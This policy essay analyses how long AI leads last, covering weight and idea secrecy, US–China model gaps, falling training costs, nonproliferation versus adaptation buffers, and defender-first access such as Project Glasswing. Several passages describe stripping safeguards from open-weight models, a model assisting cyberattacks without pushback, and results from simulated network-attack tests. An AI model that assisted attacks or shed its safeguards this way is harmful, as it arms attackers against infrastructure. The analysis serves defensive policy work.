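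The surest defence is not to sell the model. A laboratory can use its best model internally or give it to selected partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and sell only weaker ones. Competitors would then learn from an older model. But the laboratory would give up revenue that pays for its next model, and the society would get fewer of the benefits meant to justify building it. A model shared only with selected partners can also leak. RAND counts at least one leading model, and arguably two, that leaked irreversibly. Meta's first Llama model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024 both leaked after their developers had shared them with outsiders.

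### Keeping ideas secret

Methods are harder to protect than weights because the same idea may be in code, documents, slides and dozens of people's heads at once. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report from July 2026, lists 44 ways in which an idea could leak (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026). Some of the most valuable ideas are simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call, including the attention mechanism behind nearly all language models.

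A stolen idea, such as a better training method, can be worth more than a stolen model, because the thief can use it to improve every model it builds from then on, whereas a stolen model becomes outdated. But the thief needs compute, data and engineers to use the method, so chip controls reduce the value of stolen ideas as well.

Secrecy protects an idea only until a competitor finds it independently, often within months. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other laboratories followed within months. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because competitors try much harder once they know something can be done. Any company that sells a new ability shows its competitors that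 the ability is possible.

The value of secrecy can be put in a formula. Suppose that a competitor has a constant chance each month of finding an idea on its own, which would take *D* months on average, and another constant chance of learning it through a leak, which would take *L* months. The idea then stays exclusive for an average of

*DL* / (*D* + *L*)

months. With a *D* of 7 and an *L* of 12, that is 4.4 months, and perfect secrecy would add only 2.6. If competitors would need three years to find the idea themselves, perfect secrecy would extend its exclusive life from 9 months to 36. Secrecy is therefore most valuable for ideas that nobody else is close to and that leave no visible trace in the product, such as a subtle training trick. It does little for ideas that become obvious from using the model.

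Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose five security levels for ideas too, and their main principle is to divide knowledge so that few people have all of it. The lower levels are mostly ordinary good practice. The top two may require isolated buildings, government-style vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Such measures slow research, because people solve problems by talking to each other. A laboratory slowed by a tenth lengthens its lead only if the measures slow its competitors by more than a tenth.

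Restricting publication has a similar drawback. Large laboratories still follow the academic literature, and they can borrow freely from Chinese companies that publish their methods. If American and Chinese researchers both stopped publishing, each side would lose ideas it could have used, and the leader might gain no advantage. Outside researchers would also find it harder to notice that a secret method was unsafe. A narrower rule makes more sense because, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, spreading a technique for better medical reasoning is very different from spreading one that makes weapons easier to build.

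### Researchers who move

Researchers take what they know with them when they change jobs. Some leave OpenAI for smaller companies such as Mistral, while the richest laboratories hire from everyone. Epoch AI reports that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions tend to stay. Pay is probably one reason, since junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for China's lower cost of living.

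Excluding Chinese researchers could therefore strengthen China. Suppose that 90 of every 100 would stay in the United States and 10 would eventually go home with what they had learned. A ban would keep that knowledge from China but give China 90 more researchers. China would be worse off only if the knowledge each returning researcher brought was worth more than the work of nine others. Even then, the United States would have lost the 90 who would have stayed. Knowledge of the full recipe for a frontier model might be worth that much, but few employees have it. Vetting those few would do the United States much less harm than excluding a nationality, and it would also cover American citizens, who can sell secrets just as easily.

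## How long does a technological lead last?

Spies, customers and departing employees have carried technology abroad for as long as governments have tried to keep it at home. A country may lose a particular secret within a few years and still stay ahead for decades, because by then it has something better. People who fear one capability need to know how long it will stay exclusive, while those who want the stronger army or the better bargaining position care more about how long their side will stay ahead overall.

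### Three Cold War leads

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949, four years and six weeks later. The US government had guarded the technology closely. A 1946 law stopped it from sharing bomb secrets even with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the weapon. The Americans and British also tried to buy up the world's rich uranium ore, so the Soviet Union mined poorer ore in Central Asia and Eastern Europe.

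Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American atomic bomb before it was finished, and the first Soviet bomb was a near copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), estimates that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spies. On that estimate, perfect secrecy would have extended the American monopoly from four years to six or seven. Weeks before the first Soviet test, the CIA thought the most likely date for it was 1953.

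Britain gave up a lead in jet engines in 1946, when the government allowed Rolls-Royce to export a few dozen engines to the Soviet Union, including the Nene, one of the most powerful in the world. Soviet engineers took them apart, worked out the alloys and had copies in production in about two years. The copies powered the MiG-15 fighter, which outflew most Western aircraft when it appeared over Korea in 1950. The Belfer Center study concludes that people can die when a government overlooks the military uses of a commercial product.

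CoCom, a committee of the United States and its allies, restricted sales of strategic goods to communist countries from 1950 to 1994. Its best-known failure began in 1981, when a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba agreed to sell large milling machines to a Leningrad shipyard, which could use them to make quieter submarine propellers. The Norwegian company Kongsberg supplied the computers that controlled the machines, and the exporters declared them on official forms as a simpler type. CoCom learned of the sale only because an employee of a Japanese trading company wrote to it in 1985. American officials blamed the machines for the loss of a long-held advantage in tracking Soviet submarines. But those submarines had started getting quieter in the late 1970s, before the machines arrived, and Norwegian police found that firms in other CoCom countries had sold similar equipment earlier.

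CoCom's export controls leaked constantly, yet the West stayed ahead in most of the technologies they covered. This was possible because a follower that copies each generation only once it is on sale may never catch up, even if every copy succeeds. For example, IBM announced its System/360 family of computers in 1964, and the Soviet bloc chose to copy it instead of developing its own designs further. The copies went into production in about 1972, two years after IBM had announced its next family.

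### Why copying weapons has become harder

Soviet engineers needed about two years to copy a British jet engine in the 1940s. China, with far more money and much better spying, struggled for decades to make a first-rate fighter engine. Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli explain the difference in "Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet" (*International Security*, 2019).

In "Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet" (2019), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue that weapons have become too complex for followers to gain an advantage by skipping the pioneer's expensive mistakes. They accept that followers once had this advantage, but dispute the common view that they still do. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and has about 300,000 today. Any component can interfere with another through heat, vibration or radio noise, and the number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number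 of parts. With 500 parts there are about 125,000 pairs, and with 300,000 there are about 45 billion. Most pairs never interact, but engineers have to find the ones that do. Much of what they learn stays in the habits of teams that have worked together for years, so a follower can't get it from stolen drawings. The follower has to build up its own laboratories, suppliers and experienced staff, which costs much of what copying was supposed to save.

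Gilli and Gilli compare two attempts at imitation. Britain's battleship *Dreadnought* entered service in 1906, and Germany had a comparable ship three years later. The American F-22 stealth fighter entered service in 2005, but its Chinese counterpart, the J-20, didn't follow until 2017 and used Russian engines, even though Chinese hackers had stolen data on American stealth aircraft. The argument that only an experienced organisation can make use of stolen designs is convincing for machines like stealth fighters, but these are among the most complex machines, and two cases can't establish a general law.

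### Is AI a jet engine or a recipe?

A finished AI model is much easier to copy than a jet engine, because a copy of the weights is the working product. A good team can often work out training methods for itself.

Some AI teams are much better than others, however. In July 2026, Google trailed the leading Chinese laboratories on one popular index of AI performance, although it had far more chips than any of them. Chips, money and published papers are evidently not enough, and a good team's experience may matter as much in AI as in aircraft design. But these teams are small, and China already has several.

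Advanced chips, like jet engines, are hard to copy. ASML's most advanced chip-printing machines have more than 100,000 parts from hundreds of suppliers, and the company shipped its first prototypes in 2006. Chan told Congress in April 2026 that a Shenzhen laboratory had built a prototype of such a machine, about two decades after ASML, and that commercial use was probably still years away. ASML took about 13 years to get from prototypes to mass production of chips. China may be quicker because it knows the method works, but if Gilli and Gilli are right, probably not by much.

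A lead in chipmaking should therefore last a long time and a lead in models only a short time, and the evidence fits this. A long lead in chips helps sustain a lead in models, but it cannot keep any given model exclusive for long.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Newspapers often give the gap between American and Chinese models as a percentage. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported Bloomberg Intelligence figures of 6% in June 2026, 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a figure of about 3% in October and called it the lowest on record. But Stanford University's annual AI report had already put the gap at 2.7% in the spring, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026).

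Percentages of this kind say little about time, and they shrink as tests get too easy. In CAISI's model of testing, the difference in ability between two models with success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ is

ln(*p*₁ / (1 − *p*₁)) − ln(*p*₂ / (1 − *p*₂)).

Scores of 56% and 50% differ by 0.24 in log-odds. Scores of 96% and 90% differ by 0.98, about four times as much, though the gap is six points in both cases. Two models that both score above 90% may therefore look nearly equal when one is much better.

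Estimates in months are more useful, but they also vary with the test:

| Chinese model (2026) | Measure | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI's mixed tests | 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | Short cybersecurity tasks | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated attack on a company network | almost 7 |
| Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Kimi K3 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4.4 to 5.3 |

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* is the source of both figures for GLM-5.2. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks and looked for the American model with a similar success rate. It also ran each model ten times through the simulated network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI trusts the short tasks more because it had only a few simulated networks. In similar tests of models released between January and September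 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months, so the lead in this field had shrunk by about a third.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) a day later, but Moonshot itself ranked K3 behind the best models of Anthropic and OpenAI overall, according to Tom's Hardware's *Moonshot releases 2.8 trillion parameter Kimi K3*.

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), gives the most careful account of K3's position. Moonshot published results on 35 tests, and K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and the newer Claude Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 measured vision or work as an agent, and none covered cybersecurity, biology or very long documents. The Artificial Analysis index has a similar bias, since agent work and short programming tasks make up 58% of it. Epoch's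 index, much like CAISI's method, adjusts for the difficulty of each test, so it is harder for a developer to look good by excelling at a few popular ones. In early results on advanced mathematics, K3 trailed a seven-month-old American model.

The Epoch figure is therefore the better guide to general ability, and it is fair to say that K3 was about five months behind. Mowshowitz observes in *On Kimi K3* that the model's preliminary score lay exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* attributes the model to competent scaling-up of known methods, with far fewer resources than its American rivals had.

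Measuring the gap on a single date can also mislead, because it shifts whenever either side releases a new model. On Epoch AI's index, the American model Grok 4 scored 147 in July 2025, and a Chinese model, Qwen3, scored 145 two weeks later. By December, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 154, while DeepSeek's new V3.2 was still at about 145. The gap had grown from 2 points to about 9 in five months, without any change in policy that could explain it. The long-run average lead of seven months is a safer basis for policy than the most recent gap.

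Seven months is a large lead in software engineering. scaling01 estimates that the length of programming tasks that models can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, a model seven months ahead could complete tasks more than three times as long.

### When will the follower match today's best model?

These estimates all measure how long ago the leader had a model comparable to the follower's current best. Defenders need to know how long after a dangerous model appears the adversary will have one like it. The two figures can differ considerably when progress is uneven.

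Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, would score about 161 on Epoch's index by scaling01's estimate. K3 scored about 155.5 when it came out a little over three months later. Moonshot's models had been improving by 13.8 points a year, so the missing 5.5 points would take

12 × 5.5 / 13.8 ≈ 4.8 months.

The total is about eight months. A line fitted to all of Moonshot's models gives 8.6 months, and one fitted to the best Chinese models from any laboratory gives 11 months, with a range of about 9 to 14. Both estimates are well above K3's backward-looking gap of about five months.

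A narrow skill can spread faster than general ability. Zhipu, for example, matched Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities after five months. A defender worried about hacking should therefore plan for a five-month lead, even if the general lead is longer.

Attackers can also succeed with a less capable model. UK AISI and CAISI found that K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models did so in six and seven. If each attempt is independent, an attacker with K3 would need 22 tries for a 90% chance of at least one success, compared with two for the best American model. Where attackers can easily retry without being noticed, a large lead in reliability therefore offers rather little protection. The simulated network had no defenders to raise the alarm, so the lead should matter more when the target is well guarded.

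OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, which scored 166 in September according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, more than 10 points above K3. At its earlier rate of improvement, Moonshot would match Astra in the spring of 2027, about seven months after Astra's release. The new restrictions on rented chips and distillation may lengthen that gap. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, estimated that the gap could be as long as nine months.

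### Cheaper to use and cheaper to train

AI gets cheaper so quickly that each capability may become available to many more people even while a lead over a rival state holds steady. People often confuse the two different costs that are falling.

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the price customers pay to have a model do a task at a given standard falls about 13-fold a year. It had earlier found rates between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the standard. In UK AISI's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per cybersecurity task, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which performed about as well five months later, cost 28 cents.

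The cost of training a model that has the capability falls more slowly. Better algorithms and data reduce the amount of compute that training needs. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post revised in February 2026, compares three estimates that put this reduction at about three- to fourfold a year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) derives one of them from the falling price of using open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Compute also gets cheaper, as chips give about 49% more performance per dollar each year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026).

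Training a model of fixed ability therefore gets cheaper by a factor of about

3 × 1.49 ≈ 4.5

a year. Suppose that a new capability costs $100 million to train today, and that a large job with it costs a customer $100:

| | Today | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing the job | $100 | $7.70 | 59 cents | 5 cents |
| Training a model that can do it | $100 million | $22 million | $5 million | $1.1 million |
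| Training the best model of the time | $100 million | $350 million | $1.2 billion | $4.3 billion |

The last row uses Epoch AI's estimate that frontier training costs rise 3.5-fold a year. After three years, a company has to spend almost 4,000 times as much to be first as to match today's capability. A follower with little money keeps falling further behind the frontier, but still gets everything that frontier models could do three years earlier.

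In general, if training costs *C* today and an actor can spend *B*, the actor has to wait

ln(*C*/*B*) / ln 4.5

years. With $10 million to spend, the wait is a year and a half. With $100,000 it is 4.6 years. These sums cover only the final training run. The developer also has to pay researchers and run experiments, some of which fail, so the real wait is longer.

The rate is uncertain, but Epoch AI's own data allow a rough check. GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train in 2023. The March 2025 version of DeepSeek's V3 took 3.4 × 10²⁴, about a sixth as many, and scored 137 on the index against GPT-4's 126. The compute needed to reach GPT-4's level therefore fell by at least 2.5-fold a year. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the true rate may be tenfold or more. At tenfold, the cost after three years would be $30,000 instead of $1.1 million.

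MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates much faster progress. It tracks the least training compute that any model has needed so far to reach each level of ability, and finds that this falls 60-fold a year. At that rate, a model that takes $100 million to train would take less than $500 three years later, which is hard to believe. The measure probably understates the compute behind models trained on a bigger model's answers, because it leaves out the compute used to train the bigger model. The estimate may still describe how fast a follower's compute needs fall while it has a leader to learn from, but a leader could not expect to improve so fast.

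A criminal usually doesn't need to spend even $1.1 million, because once any developer publishes the weights of a capable enough model, getting that capability costs only the price of the chips to run it. Epoch AI calculated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The falling cost of training matters most if all the leading developers stop publishing weights, because it then sets how long a determined outsider must wait to get the capability.

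### Would a small lead compound?

All these estimates assume that progress continues much as it has. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI, might change that. Rhodium Group treats it as a matter of degree, since laboratories have used AI for years to write code and tune chips. Full automation, with models building their successors unaided, is not yet possible but may be near. Rhodium Group considers the main question in American policy to be whether full automation would give the leader a decisive advantage or take effect gradually. Anthropic and many supporters of tight controls expect a decisive advantage. Jensen Huang regards self-improvement as another ordinary step in AI development.

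The word "compound" hides an ambiguity, because a lead in time and a lead in ability behave differently. Suppose that both countries will go through the same stages of self-improvement at the same pace, and that one starts 8 months after the other. The follower is then always 8 months behind, however fast progress becomes. What grows is the difference in ability:

gap in ability = lead in time × speed of progress.

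At the recent speed of 14 index points a year, an 8-month lead amounts to about 9 points. If automated research made progress five times as fast, the same lead would amount to 47 points, more than the 40 points between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-6 Astra in 2026. The adversary's AI would then be roughly three years behind the leader's by recent standards. A lead could therefore become decisive without growing in months, as long as it lasts while progress is very fast and the leader can turn better AI into something that matters, such as secure networks or new weapons, within those months.

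The lead in time could also grow, because a leader with more compute could run more automated researchers, especially if it stopped rivals from distilling its best models. But progress might slow as the easy improvements run out. The leader would then reach a plateau, the follower would reach it 8 months later, and the advantage would disappear. Arguments for a decisive lead tend to assume that progress won't plateau early, and nobody knows whether that is true.

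Earlier technologies give Huang's side some support. The American lead in atomic bombs did not compound. The United States first tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable one three years later, a slightly shorter gap than the one between their first atomic bombs. But atomic bombs don't help to design hydrogen bombs. Computers are a closer precedent, because engineers have long used each generation to design the next. The Soviet Union never caught up in computers, yet the American lead in them did not quickly settle the Cold War. Human engineers still did most of the design work, so this precedent is weak evidence about machines that could do it alone.

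If AI self-improvement were already compounding, progress at the frontier should be speeding up. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities did speed up in late 2024, from 6 points a year to 14, but this followed the arrival of models trained to reason at length, which human researchers had developed. Since then the index has risen at a roughly constant rate. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 166 ten months later, which is still about 14 points a year. The index's units are arbitrary, and steady growth in it may conceal faster growth in what matters. Still, by September 2026 it showed no sign of the fivefold acceleration that would make an 8-month lead decisive.

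If leads in AI compounded, the leading American company should pull away from its American rivals as well as from China, since the American companies have similar chips and all use AI heavily in their own research. scaling01 found that Anthropic was improving by 25 points a year and OpenAI by 14, but Anthropic's figure was 18 without Mythos Preview. In September OpenAI took first place on the index, so the lead changed hands within months and was not compounding much.

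The most direct evidence would be how long followers take to match each new frontier model. If that time kept growing while the followers' access to chips stayed the same, Anthropic's side would have a strong case. If Chinese laboratories match Mythos Preview's general ability around the turn of the year, as their trend lines suggest, the old pattern will have held for at least one more generation.

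Outsiders may not be able to make these measurements when they matter most. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the company announced it. A laboratory whose models were rapidly improving their successors would have good reasons to keep them in-house for longer, and published comparisons would then show a stable gap while the real one grew. Governments would need regular access to unreleased models to know whether the gap was growing, and the same access to Chinese laboratories to know whether a rival's models had begun rapidly improving their successors first.

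## Does withholding AI work against terrorists and criminals?

Terrorists and criminals do not need the most advanced AI. A gang that wants to rob a bank needs only a model good enough to break into that bank, even if others have better ones. Someone can therefore support chip controls against China while thinking it hopeless to keep AI from criminals.

### The nonproliferation proposal

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the fullest case for withholding AI from terrorists and criminals. It proposes restraining great powers with the threat of sabotage. Terrorist groups and small pariah states are harder to predict, so it proposes limiting what they can do through controls on chips, secrets and the models that companies offer to the public.

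The controls on chips, which the paper calls compute security, would treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that names the chips, the buyer and any planned resale. Inspectors would visit data centres, and tamper-evident cameras would confirm that the chips were still there. As in Aguirre's plan for a halt, the chips would report their location, which they would find by timing signals from known landmarks, and stop working without a valid licence. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a landmark's signal within four milliseconds is at most 600 kilometres from that landmark.

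The information security that Hendrycks and colleagues propose is meant to protect model weights and research from well-equipped terrorists and from employees who want to publish them on principle, but not from a superpower. Keeping them from a superpower could take years and drive away foreign researchers, and Chinese nationals make up more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies. Hendrycks and colleagues worry more about publication than about theft by a superpower, because terrorists are far more likely than states to make biological weapons. They therefore want an international agreement not to publish the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist.

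Developers rely on safeguards for models that stay on a company's own machines. They train a model to refuse dangerous requests, filter the questions and answers, and add "circuit breakers" that interrupt the model when its internal activity resembles work on weapons. Identity checks would let a verified virologist ask questions that an anonymous customer could not. Some protected systems have withstood tens of thousands of attempts to bypass their safeguards before one succeeded.

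The safeguards do nothing about a model that anyone can download, and the chip controls do little because running one takes few chips. A model with a trillion weights, stored at four bits each, fits in the memory of eight H100 chips. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, would need at least 18. Officials might notice somebody gathering 80,000 chips to train a model, but they can hardly monitor everyone who has 18. The attacker who broke into South Korean financial firms in 2026 used both downloadable Chinese models and American models sold as a service, so the American safeguards did not prevent the attacks either.

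### Toner's objection

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, replied to Hendrycks and colleagues in 2025 with *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She rejects nonproliferation as the remedy but agrees that advanced AI could help someone attack a power grid or release a new pathogen, that some people would try, and that a single success might kill thousands or even millions.

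Her objection depends on what a government wants to restrict. It could restrict the frontier, meaning the most capable models at the time, or a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice make smallpox in a garage. Frontier models keep getting more expensive to build, so only a few companies can build them and a government can watch them all. A fixed capability may be extremely expensive when it first appears, but the cost of reproducing it falls steeply every year. Terrorism is a problem of fixed capabilities, because smallpox will be no less deadly once better models exist.

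Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon kept shrinking. At first, inspectors would watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. The controls would become more invasive and less effective every year. Nuclear technology has not developed this way, but an AI task that needs a world-class cluster may run on a good gaming chip only a couple of years later.

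She concludes that governments should treat the gap between frontier models and widely available ones as an adaptation buffer. This is a limited time in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. If a clear forecast of the capability is possible at time *F*, and the capability becomes widely available at time *W*, the buffer is

*W* − *F*.

Society can lengthen the lead at either end. Keeping new models private for a while delays *W*, and Toner supports this limited form of nonproliferation. Better tests and forecasts move *F* earlier, which lets defenders start before the dangerous model exists. If repairs take 12 months and the lead is five months, defenders who start four months early because of a forecast cut the exposure from seven months to three.

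Much of the preparation needs no AI. Governments can teach the operators of water and power systems what to expect, and plan how the economy would recover from a large attack. Toner also wants developers to build the best models into ordinary security software before attackers have anything similar.

Toner and Hendrycks and colleagues are closer than the title of her piece suggests. She thought they wanted denial indefinitely, but in the April 2025 version of their paper they call nonproliferation "not a permanent solution" and say that it gives policymakers time to make society more resilient. Toner has found that other supporters, when pressed, often want only a delay of a year or two. The remaining disagreement is largely about where to direct effort. The longer a government expects denial to last, the more it will spend on tracking chips rather than on repairs.

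### What Toner concedes

Toner accepts that adaptation may fail. She is pessimistic about it if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic disruption and international turmoil. Even a single threat could come too quickly. If somebody discovered a technique that suddenly made published models much better at hacking, the buffer would be zero because attackers would already have the models. The companies that run critical infrastructure might also be unable to change their habits in time.

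Very fast progress is not clearly a reason to prefer nonproliferation, because it would make each capability cheap sooner, and denial would therefore fail sooner. A better argument for nonproliferation is that even a brief denial might cover much of the dangerous period if that period is short.

She also excludes the danger that AI systems escape human control. Societies have long experience of bad people using new tools, but none of machines more capable than humans, and she is much less confident that they could adapt. Her argument does not rule out controls on frontier-scale computing. She considers export controls useless for stopping someone with eight chips in a basement, but more realistic for limiting how many actors can build a cluster of hundreds of thousands. A government could accept her argument about terrorists and still try to keep its lead over a rival state.

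### One release is enough

The date when a capability becomes widely available depends on the least cautious developer who has it. Suppose that *n* developers can build a certain model, and that each has a probability *p* of publishing its weights within a year, independently of the others. The chance that nobody publishes is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is 10%, the chance that denial holds is 59% with five developers, 35% with ten and 12% with twenty. As costs fall, more developers can build the model, so denial weakens even if none of them becomes less careful. A company in a rival state counts as much as one at home. The best open-weight models are now Chinese, so an American ban on publishing weights would do little by itself to stop anyone from getting them.

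Once a model's weights are published, nobody can recall them, and removing the model's safeguards costs little money. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 had few to remove. The Decoder reported that in tests by UK AISI and CAISI in July 2026, the model helped with cyberattacks without any pushback. Its limited skill at them protected people. On a test that gives partial credit for progress towards a working attack on the Chrome browser, it scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the leading American models, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

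That protection did not last long. Moonshot published the weights of an improved version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it did about as well as a leading Anthropic model from June when tested on three simulated networks, which were better secured than those in earlier tests. Neither model completed the hardest network. A model with a level of skill that only a closed model had in June was therefore free to download five months later.

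*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) and deliberately reduced it before releasing the weights. This is an encouraging sign that a Chinese company will hold something back without an American law requiring it. But the British results suggest that a model can lose some of its skill at writing exploits and still be good at breaking into networks. Anyone with the weights can also try to train the missing skill back in.

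Criminals may not need the best model. In *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, Sanabria (2026) found good evidence in September that attackers use AI to improve phishing messages, copy websites and carry out some steps of an attack, but little sign that they commonly used it to create zero-days, attacks on flaws that the software's maker has not yet fixed. Sanabria guesses that criminals still earn enough money from old flaws. If so, withholding the most capable models does little about most current cybercrime, and installing existing fixes would do more. This could change quickly once an AI can carry out a whole attack cheaply.

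### Giving it to defenders first

If denial can only delay, it matters who uses the capability in the meantime. Differential access means giving defenders a capability earlier, or more fully, than likely attackers. Shaun Ee and Jam Kraprayoon helped to coin the term in 2025 at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank that proposed three approaches for AI with hacking skills:

| Approach | Risk of the capability | How defenders get it | Main drawback |
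|---|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Lower | Open release, subsidies, help with adoption | Attackers can use an open release too |
| Manage access | Medium | Identity checks, monitoring, different permissions for different users | Hard to run, and slows adoption |
| Deny by default | Highest | Access for a few vetted organisations | Most defenders go without |

A developer can mix these approaches, depending on how dangerous the model is, how well an organisation could use and guard it, and how many other people depend on that organisation. A company whose software runs on a billion machines is an obvious first choice for access. A small hospital may have nobody who could supervise a powerful hacking model, so a finished security product would help it more. At the strictest extreme, a government or developer could keep the model to itself and stage attacks on other organisations' networks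 at their request, to show them their weaknesses.

Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, stress that the important difference is between attackers and defenders, and that a developer does not create it merely by withholding the model. OpenAI takes a broader approach than Anthropic, offering vetted defenders several levels of access to a cybersecurity version of GPT-5.4. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* described the present as a "defender's window", an idea close to Toner's buffer.

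### What Project Glasswing achieved

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the first large test of the idea. On 7 April 2026 the company announced that it would withhold Claude Mythos Preview from the public and give it to 12 launch partners, Anthropic itself among them, for defensive work. The others included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic added more than 40 organisations that it did not name. It offered up to $100 million worth of free use. IBM announced in May that it had joined, and about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries followed on 2 June, as Mosk (2026) recounts in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*

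Besides the record month of repairs to the Firefox browser, the early results include more than 10,000 serious flaws that partners found within a month, according to Anthropic. Most of these were still unpublished at the time, so the figure shows how fast the model finds flaws but gives little indication of how fast people repair them.

Mosk measured the effect using public records of about 177,000 software flaws. Because AI was improving for everybody, Mosk compared the change at Glasswing firms after April with the change at Chinese firms, which Anthropic's rules bar from using any of its models. Relative to the Chinese firms, the Glasswing firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, an increase of about 36 per firm each month, and disclosed about two and a half times as many high-impact flaws. They took no longer than before to repair flaws reported to them.

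The finding that Mythos Preview helped its users find more flaws looks solid, even though the comparison is imperfect. Chinese firms work under different disclosure rules, and Anthropic chose its partners. But China did not change its rules around the launch, the two groups had followed similar trends before it, and a test using a mock launch date a year earlier showed no effect.

It is less clear whether this made anyone safer. The share of the Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%, but the number of exploited flaws did not change. Suppose a firm used to disclose 1,000 flaws and attackers exploited 14 of them. If it now discloses 2,500 and attackers still exploit 14, the share falls by 60% although nobody has prevented an attack.

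Publishing so many flaws did not lead to more exploitation, despite the common fear that it would give attackers a list of targets. The larger benefit may come later, when attackers get similar models and find that the flaws have been repaired. Even then, a repair protects only the users who install it, and Mosk's data cannot show how many did.

### Who went without

Excluding Chinese and Russian firms puts people outside China and Russia at risk. People in many countries use Lenovo's computers and Huawei's network equipment, and a criminal who finds a flaw in these products can attack those people too.

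Anthropic also left out the independent researchers who earn rewards for finding flaws in companies' software. Mosk estimates that after the launch, a researcher who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' software reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software, and was no less active than before. Because firms with Mythos Preview needed less help from people, firms without it got more, which partly made up for the programme's narrowness.

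Hospitals, water companies and port authorities are in a worse position than software firms. Ee and Kraprayoon point out that they run old systems, can't match what banks pay security staff, and have stayed fairly safe partly because skilled human attackers were scarce. Cheap AI attackers would remove that protection. Hospitals also have to check that a software fix won't stop their machines before they install it. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike in 2024 showed how much damage a bad one can do.

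Ee and Kraprayoon compare failing to use a head start to China's experience with Covid-19. China kept the virus out for about two years, but its vaccines were weaker than Western ones and too few elderly people took them, so a wave of deaths followed when the restrictions ended. Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to decide which organisations need help first, pay for tools that suit them, and send engineers to install them. One American programme is already spending more than $40 million on automated repair tools for hospitals and testing them on digital copies of hospital systems.

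Giving more defenders access to the model makes it harder to guard. Suppose each organisation with access has a 0.1% chance a month of letting an attacker use the model. Over five months, the chance of at least one failure is 6% with 12 organisations and 63% with 200. But such a failure is much less serious than a leak of the weights, because the developer still runs the model and can close the account. The example supports giving many defenders access, provided the developer monitors how they use the model.

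### How long the head start lasted

Zhipu's open-weight model matched Mythos Preview's hacking skills around September, five months after the announcement. Some launch partners had been using Mythos Preview since March, so they had about six months of access before then. Organisations that joined on 2 June had three months, and a hospital that never joined had no early access.

Other estimates are similar. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 matches the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. In July, UK AISI estimated a gap of four to seven months, and its December tests suggest that the gap has broadly held. In June, Ee and Kraprayoon had assumed a gap of eight months, based on past trends. A defender who relied on that figure would probably have had one to four months less than planned.

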